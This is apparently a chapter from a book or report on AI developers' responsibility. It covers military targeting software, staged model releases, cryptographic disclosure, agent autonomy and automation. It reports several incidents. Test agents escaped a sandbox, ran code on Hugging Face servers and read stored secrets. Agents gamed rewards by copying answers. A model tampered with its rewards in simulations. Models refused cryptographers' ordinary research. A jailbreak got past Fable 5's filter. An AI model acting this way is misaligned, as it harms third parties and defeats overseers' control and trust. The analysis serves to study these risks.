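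By September, Bloomberg was reporting a somewhat different explanation. Citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, it listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, as Erfan (2026) recounts in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. A French account of the same investigation, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, names Maven as the system. The earlier explanation and the newer one could both be true if the old record put the school on the list and trust in the software kept anyone from checking it. Overreliance is also a criticism of the people who used Maven, and doesn't by itself show a fault in the program.

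Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His answer is consistent with the evidence in the California case that Anthropic can't see the military's prompts. Anthropic may therefore be unable to learn from a mistake its model contributed to. Press accounts disagree about what Claude is used for. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times writes that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest.

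More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether AI had picked the school as a target. An independent investigator sent findings to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, in April. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The public therefore does not know whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, how long anyone looked at it, or whether anyone asked for newer images.

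What Maven showed its users about the age of its data matters most for judging Palantir, but that is also unknown. A designer can make a program display the date each target was last checked, or require a recent image before it plans a strike. If Palantir or the Pentagon considered such a feature and left it out to save time, that was a capability decision. The military is mostly responsible if Maven displayed a warning and officers ignored it.

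### Naming strangers through a pair of glasses

Civilian companies also make products for identifying people. Meta has been working on Name Tag, a feature for its smart glasses that would tell wearers who they are looking at. The Independent's *Meta plans to add facial recognition software to its glasses*, citing The New York Times, reports that an internal memo admitted the feature carried "safety and privacy risks". The memo also proposed launching it "during a dynamic political environment", when the groups Meta expected to attack it would be busy with other concerns. Meta said it was still considering its options.

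The feature could help blind people by telling them who had just walked into the room. Meta planned to release it first at a conference for the blind, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*. But the risk falls on people who have not bought the glasses and may not notice them, such as a woman whose stalker is wearing a pair. If Name Tag recognised only people who had agreed to it, blind users would keep much of the benefit.

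In June 2026, WIRED found large parts of a face recognition system inside the Meta AI app, though Meta had never switched it on for the public. The code turned faces into biometric signatures and compared them with a database on the user's device. It also cropped and stored the faces it did not recognise. Meta deleted the code after the report.

Meta hasn't launched Name Tag, so there is no harm to attribute to it. The memo about timing shows only that Meta expected objections and preferred to avoid them, not that it wanted anyone hurt. But companies seldom leave such clear evidence that they knew of a risk before release. If Meta had launched Name Tag and a stalker had used the glasses, the memo would have been evidence of recklessness under the *Model Penal Code*, provided that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable.

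### Whether to supply

One argument for supplying the military is that another company will do it anyway, and the record supports this. Project Maven continued after Google left, and OpenAI signed on the day Anthropic's deadline expired, so refusing probably didn't deprive the Pentagon of much for long. But refusing may have affected the terms, since OpenAI added the ban on using bought data within days of Amodei's public objections. OpenAI says it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible, and we can't tell whether it would have asked for the same wording without the dispute.

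Supporters also argue that better targeting spares civilians. It could, but a precise missile aimed at the wrong building still kills the people inside, and in Minab the problem was the list of targets. Software that connected the 2019 note to the target record might have saved the school. But speed can increase the number of mistaken strikes. If analysts approve 100 targets a day and 2% are mistakes, they make two mistaken strikes. If software cuts the error rate to 0.5% but lets them approve 1,000 targets a day, they make five. A faster campaign might still spare civilians by ending the war sooner. Judging the overall effect would take figures on strikes and civilian deaths with and without Maven, which the Pentagon hasn't published.

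The argument for refusing rests partly on what a developer knows about its own model. Anthropic had tested Claude and judged it too unreliable for autonomous weapons, which a buyer should want to know. But Anthropic's limits would not have prevented the strike on Minab if, as Amodei says, a human made the final decision. The company had ruled out machines that kill without human approval but accepted work that could help people approve targets much faster. Human approval offers little protection if the person has only a minute to check a target and the file on it is ten years old.

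Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. No one elected Amodei, and according to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it's easy to see why a general would object. Yet declining the work didn't put Anthropic in charge of the military, because the company set out its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said there were plenty.

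Deferring to elected governments also works better where they have made rules and voters can see the results. Congress has not settled whether agencies may use AI to build profiles from bought data, and the Pentagon writes much of the policy on autonomous weapons. Allowing "all lawful uses" therefore leaves many hard choices to the customer. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawmakers want Congress to set the rules itself. Lawmakers could write good rules more easily if the Pentagon released the Minab findings.

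## Releasing capabilities that can help attackers

Less than six weeks after refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. This capability is dual-use, because a bank's engineers can use it to protect their software and a thief can use it to break in. A company that opens such a model to everyone can't tell which customers are thieves, so it has to limit misuse largely through how it releases the model.

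### What a company can still take back

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, share it with selected partners, sell it to the public as a monitored service, or publish the weights. In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users and widens access later.

| Option | What the company can still change | What it can observe | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Everything | All use, if it monitors its own staff | The whole model, unless someone has stolen the weights |
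| Selected partners, on the company's servers | The model, its safeguards and the list of partners | Partners' requests, as far as the contract allows | Access for one partner or all of them |
| Monitored public service | The model and its safeguards | Requests and answers, for as long as it keeps them | Access for everyone, within hours |
| Open weights | Only later versions | Very little | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

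Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters and train it further until it stops refusing requests. The company also has difficulty monitoring a partner that has its own copy, as Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon showed.

Capabilities can also leak when a developer restricts access to a model or offers it as a public service. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) reports that a small group of unauthorised users got into Mythos despite the restrictions. Rivals can also send a public service huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers (distillation). The original developer can't withdraw the resulting model or add safeguards to it.

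### How much a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious attacks a year with existing tools, and a new model would raise that to 130. Its marginal risk is 30 attacks a year. If a rival's model is already on sale and would raise the number to 125 by itself, the new one adds only 5. If there is no rival yet but an equally capable model will arrive in six months, the release adds 30 attacks a year for only those six months, or about 15 in total. Each of these comparisons is defensible, so a company that wants to release its model can easily choose the one that gives the lowest figure.

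The most careful public estimate of what Mythos Preview added is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to break in. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index and also examines what the model's users found.

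| Compared with | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| The trend in index scores since early 2025 | About seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Much better at developing exploits, although an early version of Mythos Preview was about level |
| Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in 2025 | 142% more in April 2026 and 262% more in May |
| AI scanners that had already checked curl, a heavily audited piece of software | One more flaw, of low severity, and four false alarms |

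The rise in recorded flaws is the most dramatic result and the hardest to interpret, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model for this work, so people were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in developing exploits, but its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found an improvement, at a time when other models were already improving quickly.

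This result supports restricting the model more than the overall uncertainty might suggest. An attacker needs a working exploit, whereas a defender can often repair a flaw without one. (Exploits do help defenders check that a flaw is real, and this saved the model's users time.)

Comparing each release only with what is already available also lets small increases add up. Suppose a rule permits any release that adds no more than 10% to what attackers can do. Eight successive releases at that limit would all pass, but attackers could then do 1.1^8, or about 2.1, times as much as at the start. A fixed baseline prevents this, as do the absolute capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks. But a fixed baseline gradually becomes unfair, because it treats abilities that everyone has had for years as if the new model had added them.

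### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

By the time it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws that the makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker remotely crash a machine just by connecting to it.

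Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company shared the model for defence. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted to give defenders a head start before other developers caught up, which it later predicted would take 6 to 12 months. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

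On 2 June 2026, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and it added about 150 organisations to the project. It wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and described the model's safeguards as robust enough.

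These statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic later said that it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, and that outsiders had spent the preceding weeks attacking the safeguards, so the safeguards must have existed in some form on 2 June. Perhaps the last test results arrived that week. Anthropic also settled for less than the strong and precise safeguards it had been looking for in the earlier post. In the launch announcement, it said its priority had been to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

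Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners on the same day. The two differ in their classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When the classifiers detect a request about hacking, attempted distillation or most topics in biology and chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

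The model therefore still had its hacking skill, and the company released it behind a filter despite the risk that the filter would fail. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model that make its safeguards fail. Testers in a public bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic claimed only that breaking the filter would be slow and costly enough for the company to notice, not that the filter was unbreakable.

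The bet ran into trouble within three days. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern.

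Anthropic argued that Fable 5 added little risk beyond what other models already posed. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In an open letter described in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), more than 40 security specialists similarly argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Alex Stamos, who led the group, said that only the restricted Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

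The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

If Anthropic's tests are right, this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The release may still have been unsafe, because a later jailbreak might give attackers access to the skills that other models lack. On the day it suspended access, Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm, but the model had been public for only three days. The April restriction is easier to defend, because the company had evidence of a large jump in a dangerous skill and waiting gave software makers time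 to repair existing flaws.

### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI took a different kind of risk in August 2025, when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. It could not add a better classifier later, so its researchers tried to find out in advance what the worst users might do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how they trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using tasks related to creating biological threats and a set of hacking exercises. They then compared it with other models.

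Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a model OpenAI already offered as a service and had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the state of the art by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

Training the model to misbehave was a much fairer test than asking the finished product to misbehave and counting the refusals. But the comparison with o3 leaves out part of the risk, since OpenAI could monitor o3's users and cut them off. The comparison with other open-weight models can miss risk that builds up in small steps, because gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next release. The test also measured only what OpenAI's researchers could get out of the model in 2025, and OpenAI can't withdraw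 the weights if somebody later finds a way to get more out of it.

The company had been more cautious with a far weaker model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young computer scientists had published their own replica. Withholding the full model gave OpenAI some months to look for misuse, but it couldn't have kept the capability from the public for long.

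### When one optimist is enough

The replica of GPT-2 is an example of a situation that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* in 2016. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each honestly tries to judge whether it would do more good than harm. Even if it would do more harm, it happens as soon as one person misjudges it badly enough to go ahead, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic.

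Suppose that releasing a certain capability would be harmful, that five developers have it, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. If at least three of the five had to agree before anyone could release it, the chance of a release would fall below 1%. The problem also arises when some developers are more likely to err than others. If one has a 40% chance of error and the other four have 2.5% each, the average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one releases it rises to about 46%.

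Developers that rely on the same benchmarks, outside testers or published research tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, where all five follow one faulty test, the chance of a release is only 10%, but when it happens, all five make the same mistake.

Independence also fails when developers react to one another. Once one has published a capability, the next release adds almost no risk, so the others can follow without making an error by the standard of marginal risk. A public warning can have the opposite effect if a developer hears why a rival held back and then tests its own model harder.

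Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position lean towards conformity. A developer that sees others with similar evidence holding back should suspect that its own estimate is too optimistic. They admit that the rule might not have a good historical record, since much progress came from individuals who went ahead when most of their contemporaries disapproved. A licensing law could also stop the most optimistic developer from deciding alone.

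The curse also applies in reverse, when any one party can block something useful. If the security specialists were right about Fable 5, the order of 12 June was this kind of mistake. The argument assumes everyone means well, so it doesn't cover a company that recognises the danger and releases the capability anyway for the money.

### Weaknesses with no patch

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to make a similar decision about what knowledge to disclose. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

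When researchers find an ordinary software flaw, they can tell the developer, wait for a fix and then publish, as Anthropic did with OpenBSD. These weaknesses, however, are in the underlying mathematics, so everyone who uses the affected algorithms has to replace them. The two companies had expected to take several years to replace the algorithms in their own systems, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Other organisations may need longer, and a method, like model weights, is hard to withdraw once published.

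Anthropic has published other cryptographic results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), released in July, described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on the mathematics behind new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. One described a new attack on these standards, but *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The decisions fit a sensible rule of publishing results unless someone might soon be able to use them in an attack, though neither company has stated such a rule.

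Because two companies found weaknesses separately, others probably can too. Publishing therefore adds less risk than it otherwise would, but secrecy will also only work for a while. Either company could have published alone, so by coordinating they avoided the worst of the unilateralist's curse, in which whoever is least worried about a risk decides for everyone.

Within days, secrecy about the details left room for increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from exposure (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). An organisation that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't tell which of its systems to replace first. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes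 means waiting. That seems right for the methods, but less clearly so for the names of the algorithms.

### Openness and the cost of withholding

Open weights let outsiders examine how a model works without asking its maker's permission. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, argue that this independent scrutiny makes AI safer. They add that developers who build on open models can control their own safety tools and avoid unexpected changes. GPT-4o users experienced such a change in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made the model excessively flattering.

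François and colleagues also draw on a long dispute about publishing hacking tools. They cite CISA, America's cybersecurity agency, which described a general consensus among security specialists that publishing these tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get the tools anyway.

This precedent applies well to a model whose skills are already common, but less well to a sudden jump such as Mythos Preview. By June, according to Anthropic, defenders were finding flaws faster than they could check, report and repair them. If defenders repair 90% of 10,000 serious flaws, 1,000 are left, and an attacker may need only one. Giving both sides the same model on the same day would therefore favour attackers until the repairs caught up.

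The case for openness is stronger on competition and power. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic, a private company, chose which organisations could protect themselves first, and it started mainly with large American firms. Yet it expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 also gives degraded answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. There may be safety reasons for this, but it makes the model less useful to anyone who wants to compete with Anthropic.

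Restricted access also makes a company's claims hard to check. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. The complaint was only partly fair, since the AI Security Institute and Anthropic's partners did test the model, although most researchers could not.

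Academic cryptographers may have the most to lose. Their field depends on people trying to break its systems, and *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that such testing strengthens them. The joint statement cited Goldwasser in support of continued research, but also announced more safeguards to stop the companies' models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Three days later, the cryptographer Paul Grubbs wrote in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026) that models were refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic work, though they would readily have done so a few weeks earlier. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but fears that the restrictions could give the National Security Agency the control over public research that it has sought at various times over the past half century.

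Giving verified researchers access would reduce this damage. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that offers qualifying security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, with fewer blocks. A similar arrangement could work for cryptographers, though academics would still need a company's approval to do research that might embarrass it.

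## Building AI to act alone, improve itself and replace workers

Anthropic had to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview only because it had built a model that could find and exploit software flaws with little help. A company chooses what kind of AI to work towards long before it has a product to release, and that choice determines much of what it later has to restrict. The leading developers are working towards agents that need little supervision and AI that does AI research, and some want systems that can do most paid work.

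### Stated goals and admitted risks

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it wants to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. A further step would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor.

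The ambition to build AI that outdoes people at their jobs is older. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) quotes OpenAI's mission statement, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also quotes Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who wanted to solve intelligence and use it to "solve everything else", and Yann LeCun, whose goal for Facebook's AI lab was "human-level AI". Drew, in *Anthropic Sounds Alarm on Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that a newer company, Recursive Superintelligence, raised $650 million to build a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs".

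OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a similar danger. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their makers did not intend. If such models build their successors, these faults could become more frequent and harder to understand, until people lose control.

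Both companies are continuing. OpenAI's main reasons are that an automated researcher could also work on safety and that cheaper research would spread the benefits of AI. It adds that these are reasons to build useful research tools, not necessarily to pursue rapid self-improvement.

Companies have already made some progress toward AI that improves itself. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. Anthropic also tests each new model on the same task, making a small training program run faster. In May 2025 its best model made the program about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

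In another experiment, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. So people still direct the research at both companies, and Anthropic expects that to continue for a while even as most of the other work is automated.

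These admissions matter for judging fault because the companies acknowledged the risk in writing. Whether going ahead is reckless depends on whether the goal justifies the risk, which depends partly on whether a less risky kind of AI could achieve the same goal.

### Autonomy as a choice

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer can choose how much control to give a system, and they distinguish five levels of control. The last column of the table below applies these levels to an invented complaints desk.

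| Level | What the model decides | At a complaints desk |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a complaint |
| Router | Which of the developer's paths to follow | Sends it to billing or repairs |
| Tool call | How to use a function | Picks the search terms for finding the order |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and for how long | Searches, refunds and writes to the customer until it considers the case closed |
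| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes a program that changes the refund records |

At the first four levels, developers control the code the system can use, so they can block whole kinds of action in advance, such as contact with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can cause a breach that nobody foresaw. Errors also accumulate over many steps, and people tend to trust a system that is usually right. Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomy can make a system more helpful, but they found no clear benefit in giving up human control completely. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other systems.

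The line Mitchell and colleagues draw is hard to apply to current products. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, and they are among the most useful products AI companies sell. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent confined to a sandbox (a sealed test environment) might still be acceptable, but only if it can't get out.

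In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" without agency or goals. It would explain what it observes and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and choose experiments. It could also check other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate was too high.

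The Scientist AI is designed to avoid two sources of goals. Ordinary language models learn by imitating text, including text by people pursuing their own goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes labeling most text as somebody's claim, so that the model would treat a plea to stay alive as evidence about its author and not as a pattern to copy. Developers also usually reward a model for the effects of its answers, such as a user's approval, but the Scientist AI would get no reward for anything its predictions caused.

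The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Roughly, they argue that a predictor could do serious damage only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors would do that, and nothing in the training would favour them. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or misuse, and someone could still use the predictor as a component of an agent. There is also no finished method for labelling the text, only a list of requirements. A company could fund this research, but it can't yet replace the agents it sells with a Scientist AI.

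Siddarth and colleagues make the more basic argument that independence from people is a poor measure of intelligence. People solve problems largely through institutions and shared memory, and technologies such as the internet succeeded by connecting people. The paper's example of a better target is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better than people at this, and the predictions help medical researchers with work they still do themselves. AlphaFold came from one of the companies the paper criticises, which suggests that a lab can pursue both kinds of project.

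### Would someone else build the agents anyway?

Critics of these proposals reply that agents are more useful. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a system that only gives advice will be less intelligent and less valuable than one that acts and learns from the results. An incident at Anthropic supports this. After a routine upgrade, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers, and it tried one setting after another on the running jobs, whereas a system that only gave advice would have had to wait for somebody to make each change. Claude found the cause in about two hours, compared with the usual two or three days.

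So a company that sold only advice would probably lose customers. But knowing that a product is valuable to its buyer isn't enough to decide whether other people should bear the risk. Claude also didn't need full autonomy in this example, since the engineer chose the problem and could have limited what Claude could change.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that engineers can't simply choose to make an AI system docile, because training it to be more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent. If that is right, developers have less choice about autonomy than Mitchell and colleagues suppose. They can still choose how capable a system to train, though, and they would have a weaker excuse if it later acted on its own in a way nobody wanted.

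Others think the debate is pointless because somebody will build the agents anyway. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the choice between agents that automate whole jobs and tools that assist people "a false choice". They think the only real decision is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to cause it. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects this determinism and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others.

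Earlier cases partly support each side. Young researchers replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, and OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. But restricting Mythos Preview for a few months gave software makers time to repair flaws, which suggests that delaying a technology can reduce the damage it does even if its arrival is inevitable.

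Many people inside the companies also doubt that the pace of AI development is fixed. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", to help build the means to slow development if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories said that competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone.

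Some developers argue that they can do more good by staying at the frontier than by dropping out. Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would change who leads but accomplish little else, and that a badly designed slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. It expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, but nobody can test this until there is a way to verify that they have. Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic was calling for a slowdown while it remained one of the leading developers.

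Leading the field lets a company make some safer choices. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. But staying ahead also requires a company to take risks, and in the summer of 2026 outsiders bore some of those risks.

### The agents that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI had been testing whether its models could find and exploit software flaws by themselves. Trying to do well on the test, the agents used a tool for storing software as a message board, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in the tool to reach the internet.

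One of the victims was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and employed Mitchell and colleagues when they wrote their paper. According to Axios' summary of OpenAI's technical report, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. Two models were involved, and the main one was a research model that OpenAI had never released.

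Anthropic then found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an external testing environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions online. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

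The escapes were malfunctions. The companies wanted the models to attack practice targets, not Hugging Face or anyone else. But training may have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received full credit. Like the email helper in Critch and Russell's story, the agents learned from a reward that did not match what their makers wanted.

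Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 exercises that its staff or monitoring had identified as open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own rewards. The model did not behave as badly before this training, and neither did several of the company's public models. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such behaviour. It doesn't show how much such rewards contributed to the real incidents, because the experiment concentrated flawed exercises that a normal training run would mix with many sound ones.

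The companies had nevertheless chosen to take the risk of training models that could hack, and they tested these models without the usual safeguards in environments that were not secure enough. Anthropic admits it relied largely on a single layer of defence. By spring 2026 it was also producing training exercises faster than it could check them. When it froze changes for about a month in April, it found problems in more than 10% of the exercises.

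OpenAI had also received warnings. In May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the board, but the staff on call let the test continue. The worst break-ins came weeks later. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. This looks like negligence if the staff on call did not understand what they were seeing, and more like recklessness if someone with the authority to stop the test knew that agents were getting out.

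The companies had a good reason for turning safeguards off. A model that refuses to hack during a test might still hack for someone who gets around the refusal, so a developer has to measure what the model can do without safeguards. The decision to restrict Mythos Preview depended on such tests. But the experts interviewed for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Anthropic now asks testers to cut off internet access by default, verify that it is off before every test, tell the model what is off limits, confirm that the task is solvable and have a monitor that can end the exercise. All of these steps were possible before July. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test, so the damage to it was an externality.

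After the incidents, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. So companies can pause at least briefly, but a partial pause may just shift the work to other models. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure computers because of the model's hacking ability. Over the next week, Astra's use of computing power in the training OpenAI tracked fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

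### Replacing workers or assisting them

An agent that stays in its sandbox and does its job perfectly can still put someone out of work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe two opposing effects of automation on demand for workers. The displacement effect reduces demand when machines take over workers' tasks. The productivity effect increases demand elsewhere, because automation lowers costs and people spend the savings on other things. New technology can also create new tasks for people, which they call reinstatement.

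Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for inventions that are just good enough to replace people. If an hour of a clerk's work costs $20 and a machine can do it for $19, a firm that buys the machine saves $1 an hour, while the clerk loses $20. A saving that small creates hardly any demand for other workers.

Whether society gains depends on what the clerk does next. If the clerk finds other work worth $20 an hour, nobody loses and the firm's $1 is a net gain. If the best job available pays $12, the clerk loses $8 and the firm gains $1, for a net loss of $7. The firm has no reason to count the clerk's loss. If the machine instead costs $4, the firm saves $16, for a net gain of $8 even if the clerk takes the $12 job. The clerk is still $8 worse off unless the clerk gets a share of the gain.

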